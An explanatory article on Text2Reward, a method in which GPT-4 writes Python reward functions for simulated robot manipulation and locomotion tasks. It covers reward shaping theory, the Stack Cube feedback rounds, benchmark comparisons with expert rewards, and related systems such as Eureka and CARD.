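# Text2Reward: using a language model to write dense reward functions for robot reinforcement learning

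## Why robots need dense rewards and why they are hard to write

Text2Reward is a method for training robots in simulation. A person describes a goal in one sentence, a large language model turns the sentence into a short Python program that scores the robot's behaviour, and a learning algorithm trains the robot to score well. Xie, Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in *Text2Reward*, which went online on 20 September 2023 and was a spotlight poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. They did most of the work at the University of Hong Kong, with co-authors at institutions including Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft Research and the University of Waterloo. They reported that on 13 of 17 simulated object-handling tasks, the generated programs worked about as well as, or better than, programs written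 by experts.

The scoring program is a reward function, and it is notoriously hard to write because of how robots learn from it.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error in an environment, which here is a physics simulation of a robot and some objects. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the arm's joint angles and the position of a cube, and selects an action, such as a small movement of the arm. The simulator computes what happens next, and the reward function returns a number for that step, called the reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to success or a time limit. The policy is the controller that maps observations to actions. It usually begins as a neural network with random weights, so at first the arm moves aimlessly.

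Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect, and the total normally counts later rewards for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the standard formula for this total, the return from time t:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

R is the reward at each step. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

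The discount factor, γ, determines how much a future reward counts now, so a reward given only at the end of a long task has very little influence on the first moves. Xie and colleagues used two learning algorithms on ManiSkill2, a benchmark of simulated object-handling tasks. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), they set γ to 0.85 and ran episodes of 100 steps. At that setting, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.04 if it is 20 steps away and less than a ten-millionth if it is 100 steps away. With soft actor-critic (SAC), they set γ to 0.95, which gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of about 0.006.

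The agent never reads the sentence "stack the cubes". Whatever it learns about the goal, it learns from the reward.

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and stages

The easiest reward to write is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the robot has completed the task and 0 otherwise. It contains only the definition of success, so there is little to get wrong. But an untrained policy may never receive a reward of 1.

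In Stack Cube, a ManiSkill2 task, the robot has to reach a cube, grasp it, place it on another cube and release it so that it stays still. Suppose, for illustration, that a randomly moving arm completes each stage 5% of the time, given that it has completed the one before. It then completes all four in 0.05⁴ of episodes, or about 1 in 160,000. At 100 steps an episode, the first reward arrives after an average of 16 million simulated steps. Until then every episode scores zero, which gives the algorithm no basis for ranking one attempt above another. The true odds could easily be worse, since 5% is a generous estimate for grasping a small cube by accident.

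Klissarov and colleagues distinguish two problems that both apply here. Exploration is the problem of collecting useful experience. Credit assignment is the problem of determining which decisions produced an outcome. It remains even after a lucky success, because the successful episode contains dozens of actions that may or may not have mattered.

Animal trainers have long faced the same difficulty. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the complete performance may never give a treat, so the trainer first rewards the dog for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, and then for picking them up. Reward shaping applies this idea to machines. The designer adds intermediate reward terms so that the agent learns faster. A dense reward gives a graded signal at every step,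 for example for moving closer to an object.

The gain is large. Under the same invented 5%, an agent that earns something for each stage meets its first reward after about 20 episodes. Once it reaches the cube reliably, another 20 or so attempts should turn up a grasp, and so on through the task. The waiting times add instead of multiplying. (Learning a stage takes far longer than stumbling on it once, so 80 episodes is a floor and no kind of estimate.)

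A single graded term is rarely enough, because the useful thing to do changes along the way. Closeness between gripper and cube is a good guide until the robot holds the cube, and a bad one when the time comes to let go. A staged reward deals with this through if-else conditions. For stacking, it might look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

- While the gripper is empty, the reward lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the gripper nears the cube.
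- While the gripper holds the cube, the reward is 1 plus a term between 0 and 1 that rises as the cube nears the spot above the other cube.
- Once the cube rests on the other one, the reward is 2 plus a term for an open gripper and a motionless cube.

Without the offset of 1, the robot's reward would drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 when it gripped the cube far from its destination, and it would learn not to grip it. Someone has to choose the offsets of 1 and 2, the distance scales, and the test for whether the robot is holding the cube. A mistake in any of them can spoil the result without causing an error message.

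### When an added reward changes the task

Extra rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

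Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides for a University of Toronto course, shows the failure with simple arithmetic. A cyclist moves along a short row of positions. Every move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one move forward and one move back together earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats the pair forever collects more reward than it could by going to the goal. With γ at 0.99, the loop would be worth only about 51, and going to the goal would earn more. Whether a careless bonus does damage therefore depends on quantities that are hard to judge by eye.

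The bicycle reward is an example of reward misspecification, where a reward ranks an unintended outcome at or above the intended one. The circling agent exploited this flaw to earn a high reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. A misspecified reward may be harmless if the agent never finds the flaw during training.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established which added terms are safe. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state s of the environment. For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to the ordinary reward the term

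F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest expected return, then stays the same.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The Φ(s₀) term depends on where the episode began, which no policy can influence. The Φ(s_T) term goes to zero in a task that runs indefinitely, provided Φ is bounded. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds the condition that this term must not depend on the agent's actions. Designers usually ensure this by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Every policy's return from a given start then shifts by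 the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

If the potential rises by 3 with each position in Klassen's cyclist example, the forward move still gets its bonus of 3, but the backward move now loses 3. Together the two moves give (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same total as without the bonus, so the cyclist no longer gains reward by repeating them.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added term may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Many bonuses without this guarantee still work well in practice. Parr notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Klassen explains that the ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. Designers therefore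 use rough substitutes such as distances and counts of completed subgoals.

Little of this protection applies to the rewards that matter for Text2Reward. The staged reward sketched above rewards the robot at every step for being near the cube, so a robot that just hovers there keeps collecting reward. A potential-based term would instead reward it for getting nearer. A more basic problem is that the 1999 theorem covers only the comparison between a task reward and the same reward plus F, while the generated program replaces the task reward entirely. Bahrpeyma classes such programs as reward replacement, for which asking whether the optimum is unchanged has no meaning unless someone constructs an explicit link back to the original task. Anyone who trains on such a reward therefore needs to check the outcome separately, usually with the success rate, which is the share of test episodes that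 meet the task's completion condition.

### Ways of obtaining a reward in 2023

Most robotics researchers who needed a dense reward wrote it themselves. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology say that designing and tuning rewards is often the main challenge in reinforcement learning, and warn that naive rewards can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants. In Parr's example from robot soccer, a robot rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring may "vibrate" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without ever trying to score. Adjusting the weights can fix this, but the only way to judge new weights is to train again. Training one ManiSkill2 policy took Xie and colleagues between half an hour and ten hours on a rented cloud machine with one graphics processor. Ten revisions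 of the reward for a hard task could take about four days.

In inverse reinforcement learning, someone demonstrates the task, for instance by steering the robot, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. The designer does not have to write the reward function, but the method needs many good demonstrations, which are hard to get for rare or complicated tasks.

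Preference learning requires less skill from people because they only have to pick the better of two behaviours, not perform the task. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and its output serves as the reward. Collecting the comparisons still takes time and money. Xie and colleagues also argue that both approaches usually produce a neural network as the reward, which people cannot interpret and which does not generalize beyond its training data. The lack of interpretability seems the stronger objection, because an engineer can find and change a wrong threshold in code but has no comparable way to repair a network's weights.

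The closest forerunner of Text2Reward came from Google DeepMind a few months earlier. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, started from the observation that people describe outcomes ("robot standing up") and hardly ever motor forces, so that ordinary language lies closer to a reward than to a motor command. Their reward has a preset form:

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

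Each rᵢ measures the gap between some quantity and a target ψᵢ, such as the current height of the robot's torso minus the height the user wants. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that penalty counts. Engineers write the gap terms in advance, and the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, supplies the targets and weights.

It first prompts GPT-4 to expand the user's request into a description of the motion, using a template with blanks for details such as torso pitch. It then prompts GPT-4 to convert the description into calls to ready-made functions. When a user requests that a robot dog stand up on two feet, the resulting code sets the target torso height to 0.7 metres and pitch to 90 degrees, with the front feet at 0.7 metres and the back feet on the ground.

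The system uses a motion planner, MuJoCo MPC, instead of training a policy. The planner uses a physics model to search for a sequence of actions that scores well, sends the sequence to the robot, and plans again from the new situation at the next control step. The user can see the motion immediately and correct it in words, rather than waiting hours for training. On 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand, Yu and colleagues reported that the system reliably handled 90%, compared with 50% for a baseline whose language model could only call preset skills.

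This convenience limits the reward to a fixed menu of terms. Xie and colleagues object that the same sum of terms applies at every time step, with no conditions to switch the robot from reaching to lifting. They add that the planner's physics model takes considerable expert labour to build. Objects with complicated surfaces are also a problem, because a single point can represent a small cube but poorly describes an office chair that the robot has to push.

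Text2Reward also starts from a plain-language request, but instead of choosing from a menu, the language model writes the entire reward function as free-form Python, including if-else stages and calls to standard numerical libraries. Reinforcement learning replaces the planner. The method requires no demonstrations or preference labels, but an expert must first describe each environment's robot and objects in code, and the user must wait for a full training run to see what behavior a reward produces.

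## From a sentence to reward code, and revising it after watching the robot

A goal such as "push the chair to the marked position" leaves out almost everything a reward function needs, such as the chair's name in the simulator's code, the way to read its position, and a test for whether it has tipped over. To fill these gaps, Xie and colleagues give GPT-4 a written description of the environment and a fixed set of hints along with the user's sentence. GPT-4 then writes the reward function from all three.

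### Describing the environment as Python classes

Someone who knows the simulator writes the description, called the environment abstraction, once for each environment. It takes the form of Python classes. A class is a template that lists the properties of a kind of object and the functions that a program can call on it. For the ManiSkill2 tasks, the classes cover the robot arm, simple rigid objects such as cubes, and jointed objects such as cabinets. These are some of the entries that reward code can use:

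| Entry | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `robot.ee_pose` | pose | position and orientation of the gripper |
| `robot.gripper_openness` | number from 0 to 1 | how far open the gripper is |
| `robot.check_grasp(obj)` | true or false | whether the gripper has hold of an object |
| `cubeA.pose.p` | three numbers | position of cube A |
| `cubeA.check_static()` | true or false | whether cube A is still |
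| `chair.get_pcd()` | N rows of three numbers | points on the chair's surface |

Xie and colleagues chose Python classes over a plain list of variables partly to save space. Cube A and cube B are both rigid objects, so their shared properties appear only once. Language models are also trained on a lot of Python, and the same layout works for a new environment. The types are useful because GPT-4 can only write correct arithmetic on a position if it is told that a position is three numbers.

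The expert who writes the abstraction does part of the reward design in advance. For example, a staged reward needs to test whether the robot is holding the cube, and `check_grasp` does this. A single point describes an office chair poorly, but with surface points the code can measure the distance from each finger to the nearest part of the chair. If the expert leaves a property out of the classes, however, GPT-4 has no proper way to reward it.

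### The goal and the hints

The user then states the goal. Some instructions in the experiments are as plain as "Open a drawer by its handle", which a user could write without having seen the code. Others are more technical. The Stack Cube instruction requires cube A to end up still, on top of cube B and out of the gripper. The instruction for turning on a faucet adds that the task is finished when the handle's "qpos" exceeds its "target qpos". These are the names of two joint positions in the Python classes, so a user who had never seen the code would be unlikely to write this instruction.

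Around the goal, the prompt has a fixed text. It lists the usual ingredients of a reward for handling objects:

- the distance between the gripper and the object
- the difference between the object's current state and its goal state
- a penalty on large actions, which keeps the robot's movements moderate
- optional further constraints on the object or the robot, where the task implies them

In the prompt, Xie and colleagues also recommend a staged reward written as nested if-else statements, and describe helper functions, such as those for calculating with rotations. They added these hints because language models' training data contains little reward code. Finally, they ask GPT-4 to explain the task step by step and then write a function called `compute_dense_reward`, which takes the robot's latest action and returns one number.

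The hints are expert knowledge about reward design, even though Xie and colleagues call the method "data-free". Every user benefits from the hints without having to supply any.

### Borrowing from a solved task

In zero-shot mode, GPT-4 gets nothing else. In few-shot mode, the prompt also includes an example instruction from another task, with reward code that works for it. The example comes from a pool of such pairs. A sentence-embedding model turns each instruction into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system retrieves the k pairs whose instructions are closest to the new one. Xie and colleagues set k to 1 because prompt length is limited. They also remove the target task's expert-written reward from the pool so that GPT-4 cannot copy it.

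Including an example in the prompt is useful because GPT-4 followed the example better than it followed advice. The fixed prompt text recommends stages, but the zero-shot rewards often just add up weighted terms. When the prompt included an example of a staged reward, GPT-4 wrote stages for the new task as well.

Even after the target task's own code is removed, the examples can still be closely related to it. The few-shot reward for Push Chair shares several details with the expert-written one, which was supposed to be withheld from GPT-4. Both add 2·exp(−10 × speed) once the chair is near its destination, and both use the same two speed thresholds to decide whether the chair is stationary. This is most likely because the benchmark's designers wrote the rewards for several tasks to one pattern, though GPT-4's training data may also have included similar code. Few-shot results therefore depend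 on how closely the examples in the pool resemble the new task. Experts have to write the first examples. Xie and colleagues propose adding generated rewards later, but someone would still have to verify them.

### Running the code and training the robot

Before training starts, the system runs the new function. If it crashes, for instance because GPT-4 used a property that doesn't exist or mixed up the dimensions of two arrays, the system sends the error message back to GPT-4, which corrects the code. The system repeats this until the function runs, which cut the share of faulty programs from about 10% to nearly zero. The check takes little time compared with hours of training on a broken reward, but it only catches code that fails to run, so it misses problems such as a badly chosen weight or a line that never takes effect.

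PPO or SAC then trains a policy on the reward. Xie and colleagues tuned the algorithm's settings for each expert-written reward and kept them fixed for the generated ones. Their released code separates generation from training, and the training script accepts any reward file, so a programmer who spots a mistake can correct it by hand.

The reward function uses positions and speeds, not images. A simulator provides these numbers directly but a real robot doesn't, so when Xie and colleagues moved trained policies to a real arm, they had to estimate the cubes' positions with a depth camera and the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in a picture.

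### Feedback from someone who sees only the result

After training, a person watches videos of the robot and looks at the learning curve, which plots success against training time. The person does not see the code. They write down what the robot did and what should change, and these remarks go into a new prompt together with the previous reward function. GPT-4 is asked to reconsider which steps are missing or wrong and to write an improved version, on which the robot trains again. GPT-4 never receives the video, so the written description is its only evidence of how the robot behaved. (Eureka and CARD, two other systems in which a language model writes reward code, automate this revision.)

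Feedback can settle what the user meant in the first place. One of the test robots, Ant, is a simulated creature with four legs, and its instruction was simply to lie down. GPT-4 wrote a reward that amounts to

r = −z − 0.1·|v|² − 0.01·Σa²,

where z is the height of the torso, v is its velocity and the a's are the torques, or turning forces, at the joints. The reward is highest when the torso is low and motionless and the joints are relaxed. No term concerns orientation, so the robot could lie on its belly or its back. After watching the result, the user wrote that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and Xie and colleagues report that the next policy lay the way the user wanted. Better code would not have helped here without the extra remark, because the original sentence did not contain the answer.

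### Stack Cube, round by round

In Stack Cube the goal was clear from the start and the difficulty lay in learning it. The first reward that Xie and colleagues print for this task begins with a test for success. If cube A is within 2.5 cm of its place on top of cube B, is still, and is not in the gripper's grasp, the reward is 5. In every other case the function adds up these terms:

- 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from the gripper to cube A
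- 1 if the gripper is holding cube A
- 1 − tanh(5e) while the gripper is holding cube A, where e is the distance in metres from the cube to its place on cube B

The tanh function turns distance into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 at zero distance, about 0.54 at 10 cm and 0.24 at 20 cm.

The trained robot picked up cube A, put it on cube B and never let go. The user described this and wrote, "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B." The robot trained on the revised reward succeeded on only some attempts, so the user asked for a "denser reward to complete the task more stably".

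Xie and colleagues print all three versions of the code but do not calculate the rewards each version gives. The values below are calculated from that code and rounded, assuming that the distance between the gripper and a cube it holds is practically zero.

| Situation | First reward | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding cube A just short of its place | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Holding it in place, cube still moving slightly | 3 | 0 | 4 |
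| Holding it in place, cube motionless | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cube released and resting in place | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Cube released and out of place | at most 1 | at most 1 | under 2 |

The first reward ranks the outcomes correctly if the episode continues after success, because a robot that lets go earns 5 per step and one that holds on earns 3. If success ended the episode, holding on would earn more in total, since the robot would get 3 at every remaining step instead of a single 5. But letting go is risky. If a release fails and the reward stays at 1 from then on, letting go is worth it only when it succeeds more than half the time, since 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. A robot that can pick the cube up again could accept worse odds, but early in training a robot is clumsy at both releasing the cube and picking it up.

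The time a cube takes to settle makes releasing it even less rewarding. While a released cube is settling, it is neither in the gripper nor motionless, so the reward is at most 1. With PPO's discount factor of 0.85, even a release that is certain to work earns less than holding on if the cube takes five or more steps to settle. With SAC's discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is 14 steps.

The example in the prompt may explain why the first Stack Cube reward doesn't encourage the robot to let go of the cube. That reward matches the expert-written reward for Pick Cube almost line by line, including the variable names and the bonus of 5. In Pick Cube, the robot only has to carry a cube to a point in the air and keep it there, so the reward doesn't need a stage for letting go. GPT-4 added the release to the test for success in Stack Cube, but it wrote no reward term to guide the robot towards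 it.

GPT-4 learned from the user's first remark which requirement the robot was failing to meet. The remark added nothing about the goal, because the instruction already required the gripper to let go. In the revised code, a penalty of 3 for holding the cube once it is in place probably mattered more than the doubled reward for a finished stack. The reward for holding the cube motionless also rose, from 3 to 5, so the break-even chance of a successful release fell only from 50% to about 44%. With the penalty, the robot earns about 0 for holding the cube while it is still moving slightly and can earn about 1 for letting go, so opening the gripper no longer brings an immediate loss. The penalty also makes the reward drop from 2.9 just short of the target to 0 on arrival, which could be why some attempts failed.

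In round 2, the reward no longer dips but climbs from 3.9 to 4 to 5 as the robot brings the cube into place and steadies it. GPT-4 also added a bonus of 3 for when the cube is free and the gripper is more than half open. But it put the bonus inside the branch that runs only while the gripper is holding the cube, so the robot can never receive it. The code runs without an error, and someone who sees only the video can't detect the mistake.

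ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* has a newer expert-written reward than the one Xie and colleagues used, and it handles the same step gradually. Once cube A is on cube B, the robot earns at least 6 per step whether or not it is holding the cube. It earns up to half a point more as the gripper opens and up to another half as the cube comes to rest, and a finished stack earns 8. Letting go is still risky if the cube might fall, but the robot no longer loses reward while a well-placed cube settles.

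### How much the feedback helped

Xie and colleagues ran two rounds of feedback on three zero-shot and three few-shot programs for Stack Cube. Starting from few-shot code, the success rate rose from zero to nearly one, and the later policies learned faster. The success rate improved much less starting from zero-shot code. They conclude that feedback depends on a reasonable first draft, and suggest that GPT-4 could write the stages first and fill in the graded terms over several rounds.

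Three programs per mode is a small sample, and GPT-4's output varied between requests because Xie and colleagues sampled it with some randomness. They did not test GPT-4 rewriting the code twice without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from having three attempts at the reward instead of one.

The paper's authors gave the feedback themselves. They followed the rule of looking only at the videos and learning curves, but they knew how reinforcement learning works, as their request for a "denser reward" shows. Xie and colleagues present the feedback loop as suitable for users with no background in programming or reinforcement learning. The remark about releasing the cube supports this claim, since anyone watching the video could have made it, but the experiment did not include such users. Martin Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi tested free-form written feedback with human participants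 in *From Words to Rewards* and reported large benefits. However, their method uses the text to train a reward model, so it doesn't show how well newcomers could steer GPT-4 through revisions of reward code.

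## How the generated rewards compare with expert-written ones

Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4's rewards with expert-written ones on 17 object-handling tasks, including Stack Cube. GPT-4 wrote its rewards without human feedback. For each task, one robot trained on GPT-4's reward and another trained on the expert-written reward that came with the benchmark.

### The 17 tasks

Ten tasks come from Meta-World, a benchmark of short tabletop jobs for a fixed arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a handle or sweeping a puck into a hole. The other seven come from ManiSkill2. Four of these use a fixed arm, and three use a robot that can also drive around to open a cabinet door, open a cabinet drawer, or push a swivel chair to a marked spot without tipping it over. Starting positions vary between episodes in both benchmarks, so the robot cannot succeed by memorizing one movement.

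GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version) wrote the reward functions zero-shot for Meta-World, and both zero-shot and few-shot for ManiSkill2. In the main comparison, Xie's team trained with five random seeds per reward function and plotted the success rate over training. Each benchmark has its own test for success, so a reward function that gave high rewards too easily could not inflate the success rate.

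On 13 of the 17 tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as the expert-written ones or better. They did better on four, with robots learning faster on Open Cabinet Door and Handle Press and reaching a higher success rate on Pick Cube and Drawer Open. "About as well" is a judgement of both speed and final success from the learning curves, with no numerical threshold.

The test favoured the experts in one respect, because the learning algorithm's settings suited their rewards. But an expert-written reward is not the best possible one, since its author needed it to work and may have stopped improving it once it did. Xie and colleagues also do not state whether each seed used a newly generated program. This matters because GPT-4's output varies, and someone who requests a single reward needs to know how often it will be bad.

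### What the example in the prompt changed

Few-shot rewards usually worked better than zero-shot ones, which Xie and colleagues attribute to clearer stages. Their printed code for Lift Cube, where the robot must raise a cube by 20 cm, illustrates the difference. The values below, calculated from that code, leave out the small penalty on large actions and assume that the gripper is at the cube's position while holding it.

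| Situation | Zero-shot reward | Few-shot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper empty, 20 cm from the cube | −0.15 | 0.24 |
| Holding the cube on the table | 0.13 | 2.24 |
| Cube at the target height, arm moving | 0.19 | 3 |
| Cube at the target height, arm still | 0.19 | 5 |

With the zero-shot reward, a robot that grips the cube but leaves it on the table has already achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain in reward, and lifting the cube adds only 0.06. With the few-shot reward, more than half of the gain comes after the grasp. Among the published examples, the practical difference was largest in Push Chair, where the robot trained on a zero-shot reward failed and the one trained on a few-shot reward solved the task reliably.

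Including an example in the prompt can also make the generated reward worse. In Turn Faucet, the few-shot function rewards turning the handle only while the gripper is holding it, much as a function for lifting a cube would. But a robot can turn a faucet by pushing the handle with one finger. The zero-shot function rewards any rotation, with or without a grasp, and it worked better.

Zero-shot also did better than few-shot on Open Cabinet Door. According to Xie and colleagues, the few-shot reward left out a term for the door's change in position. The few-shot program they print does contain such a term, worth twice the distance still to go, so either they trained on a different program or the explanation is wrong. (The few-shot reward still beat the expert's on this task, after dropping the expert's final stage of steadying the door.)

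On Pick Cube, one of the four wins, the few-shot reward has nearly the same structure as the expert-written one but different weights. GPT-4 most likely copied those weights from the example in its prompt. The few-shot reward gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, exactly the values in the expert-written reward for Lift Cube, and the few-shot reward for Lift Cube uses the expert's values for Pick Cube, 5 and 1. If GPT-4 did copy them, the few-shot reward won because weights an expert chose for Lift Cube happened to suit Pick Cube too. The paper instead presents the different weights as a sign that language models can tune a reward's numbers.

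### Do rewards need stages?

Xie and colleagues also tried Yu and colleagues' set of ready-made reward terms, with the prompt adapted to reinforcement learning. These terms treat each object as a single point, so they were usable on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks, where they did about as well as zero-shot Text2Reward.

The paper tests whether stages matter apart from this limitation by removing every if-else condition from the expert-written rewards for six ManiSkill2 tasks. The remaining terms could still measure distances to an object's whole surface. These stripped rewards matched the zero-shot ones on Lift Cube, Pick Cube and Turn Faucet, but failed on Open Cabinet Door, Open Cabinet Drawer and Push Chair.

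The paper concludes that hard tasks need staged rewards, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that these expert-written rewards need their conditions. The experts chose the weights with the conditions in place, so removing the conditions may also have upset the balance between terms. The printed zero-shot reward for Open Cabinet Door has no real stages. It adds up a distance, the door's position, an action penalty and a bonus for a motionless handle. Zero-shot rewards did well on that task, so a reward without stages can evidently be enough to open a cabinet door.

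### Walking robots, a real arm and open models

The six locomotion tasks had no expert-written rewards to compare with. GPT-4 wrote a zero-shot reward for each, and the paper's authors watched videos of 100 episodes per task and agreed on which succeeded.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg, moves in a plane) | Move forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100% |
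| Ant (four legs) | Move forward | 94% |
| Ant | Lie down | 98% |
| Ant | Wave a leg | 95% |

These figures show that the trained policies were consistent. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the rewards, because the people who built the method also decided what counted as success. For example, lying down had a 98% success rate, but in the feedback experiment a policy trained on the same instruction left the robot lying the opposite way up from what the user wanted.

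Xie and colleagues moved policies for Pick Cube and Stack Cube from the simulator to a real Franka Panda arm. This required some calibration and adding random noise. They published pictures and videos of the arm completing both tasks but gave no success rate or number of attempts, so we know that the transfer can work but not how often it does.

*Text2Reward* also tested zero-shot rewards written by two open models on Meta-World. GPT-4's rewards gave higher and steadier success on most tasks. Code Llama, with 34 billion parameters, had moderate and variable results. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse on tasks such as Drawer Open but came close to GPT-4 on Button Press. The leading open models of later years are far larger, and the gap in performance between open models and OpenAI's has narrowed. *Text2Touch* (2025) compares rewards from eight language models for rotating an object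 in a simulated robot hand. The hand completed 5.46 rotations with GPT-4o's reward, 5.42 with one from the open model Llama 3.1 405B and 5.26 with one from DeepSeek-R1.

### Programs that do not run

Xie and colleagues checked by hand 100 zero-shot and 100 few-shot programs that GPT-4 wrote for ManiSkill2 without seeing any error messages. They found faults in 13% of the zero-shot programs and 10% of the few-shot ones. The most common fault was using a property that belongs to a different class, such as reading a joint position from an object that has no joints. The rarest was importing the wrong package, at 1%.

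Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) got a much worse result when they re-ran Text2Reward for comparison with their own system, CARD, in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. They generated 16 programs for each of 12 tasks, and 48% failed to run. The failure rate ranged from 25% on Open Cabinet Door to 88% on Door Unlock.

The two counts differed in several ways. OpenAI had retired gpt-4-0314, so Sun and colleagues used the later GPT-4-1106-preview. Half of their tasks came from Meta-World, but this cannot explain the whole gap, because the six ManiSkill2 tasks alone had a failure rate of 47%. They found errors by running the code instead of reading it. The required format may also have differed. CARD's template requires a function that takes the robot's observations as an extra input and returns a breakdown of the reward along with the total. Sun's team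 lists undefined variables and departures from the template among Text2Reward's common errors, but it is unclear whether Text2Reward's programs had to fit CARD's template. Neither group varied these factors one at a time.

The difference in failure rates matters less to a user than it may seem, because the system can request a new program whenever one fails. At a 48% failure rate, it needs about two requests on average to get a program that runs. At 88%, it needs about eight, which still takes little time compared with hours of training.

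### Searching for a better reward

Text2Reward without feedback relies on one reward program, while *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month later, generates many and keeps the best. Eureka gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code with the reward removed, so nobody has to write an environment abstraction. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, and a robot trains on each one that runs. Eureka selects the program whose robot scores best on the task. The next prompt contains this program and a summary of how each reward term changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. One search lasts five rounds, and Ma's team ran five searches per task.

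Eureka used the same version of GPT-4 as Text2Reward and reported that its rewards beat human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. This result is hard to compare with Text2Reward's 13 out of 17 because the tasks were different and Eureka chose each reward from dozens of candidates using the same kind of score that was later used to evaluate it. Eureka also needs such a score before it starts, whereas Text2Reward can use feedback from a person who has watched a video.

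Ma and colleagues also had the advantage of using benchmarks that came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so that data probably included little about them. Meta-World came out in 2019, so the training data could have included its expert-written rewards, which would make Text2Reward's Meta-World results less impressive.

CARD aims for similar automation with less computation. The language model writes one reward program, and a robot trains on it. Ordinary software then compiles a report, without a language model or a person, that includes the success rate over time, the size of each reward term, and step-by-step data from the best and worst episodes. The language model uses this report to revise the program. Before training on the revision, CARD checks whether it ranks recorded successes above failures. If it doesn't, CARD skips the training run and sends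 that result to the language model. By default, CARD does two rounds of revision.

Sun and colleagues counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that each method exchanged with the language model.

| Method | Requests to the language model | Average tokens per task | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward, no feedback | 1 | 1,724 | none |
| CARD | 3 | 14,182 | automatic report |
| Eureka, one search | 96 | 662,883 | task score and training statistics |

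The Eureka count includes an initial round of 16 programs before the five rounds of revision. The Text2Reward figure excludes human feedback, which would use more tokens and, more importantly, take someone's time.

Training policies is usually a bigger burden than generating tokens. On a machine with one RTX 3090 graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed half an hour to train a policy for any Meta-World task. ManiSkill2 tasks took from half an hour for Lift Cube to 4.1 hours for Push Chair. At that speed, training on 80 candidate rewards for Push Chair would take almost two weeks, while CARD would need at most about 12 hours for its three programs. Eureka avoided this problem by using IsaacGym, a simulator that runs many copies of the task in parallel on graphics processors.

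In CARD's own zero-shot tests on 12 of Text2Reward's tasks, with five seeds each, CARD matched or beat the other methods on every task, including Text2Reward code that people had improved through feedback. It did at least as well as the expert-written reward on 10 tasks and better on three of those. The clearest gain was on Sweep Into, where the robot sweeps a puck into a hole. However, a third round of revision made the results considerably worse on Handle Press Side and Turn Faucet.

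Some of the benefit may come from having several attempts rather than from feedback, and the Stack Cube experiment did not separate the two. Ma and colleagues tested this by comparing 32 first drafts with two rounds of 16 programs, the second based on feedback. The two rounds produced better rewards on both of their benchmarks, so feedback contributed to the improvement.

### Re-runs with newer models

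Results with newer language models strengthen the case that searching for a reward can beat writing one by hand. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested Eureka with GPT-5 on 12 tasks from the current version of ManiSkill, along with their own system, which judges videos of the robot. Robots trained with rewards from either system had clearly higher success rates than those trained with the benchmark's human-written rewards. Both systems trained robots on four candidate rewards per round for five rounds, so these results do not show how good GPT-5's first draft would be.

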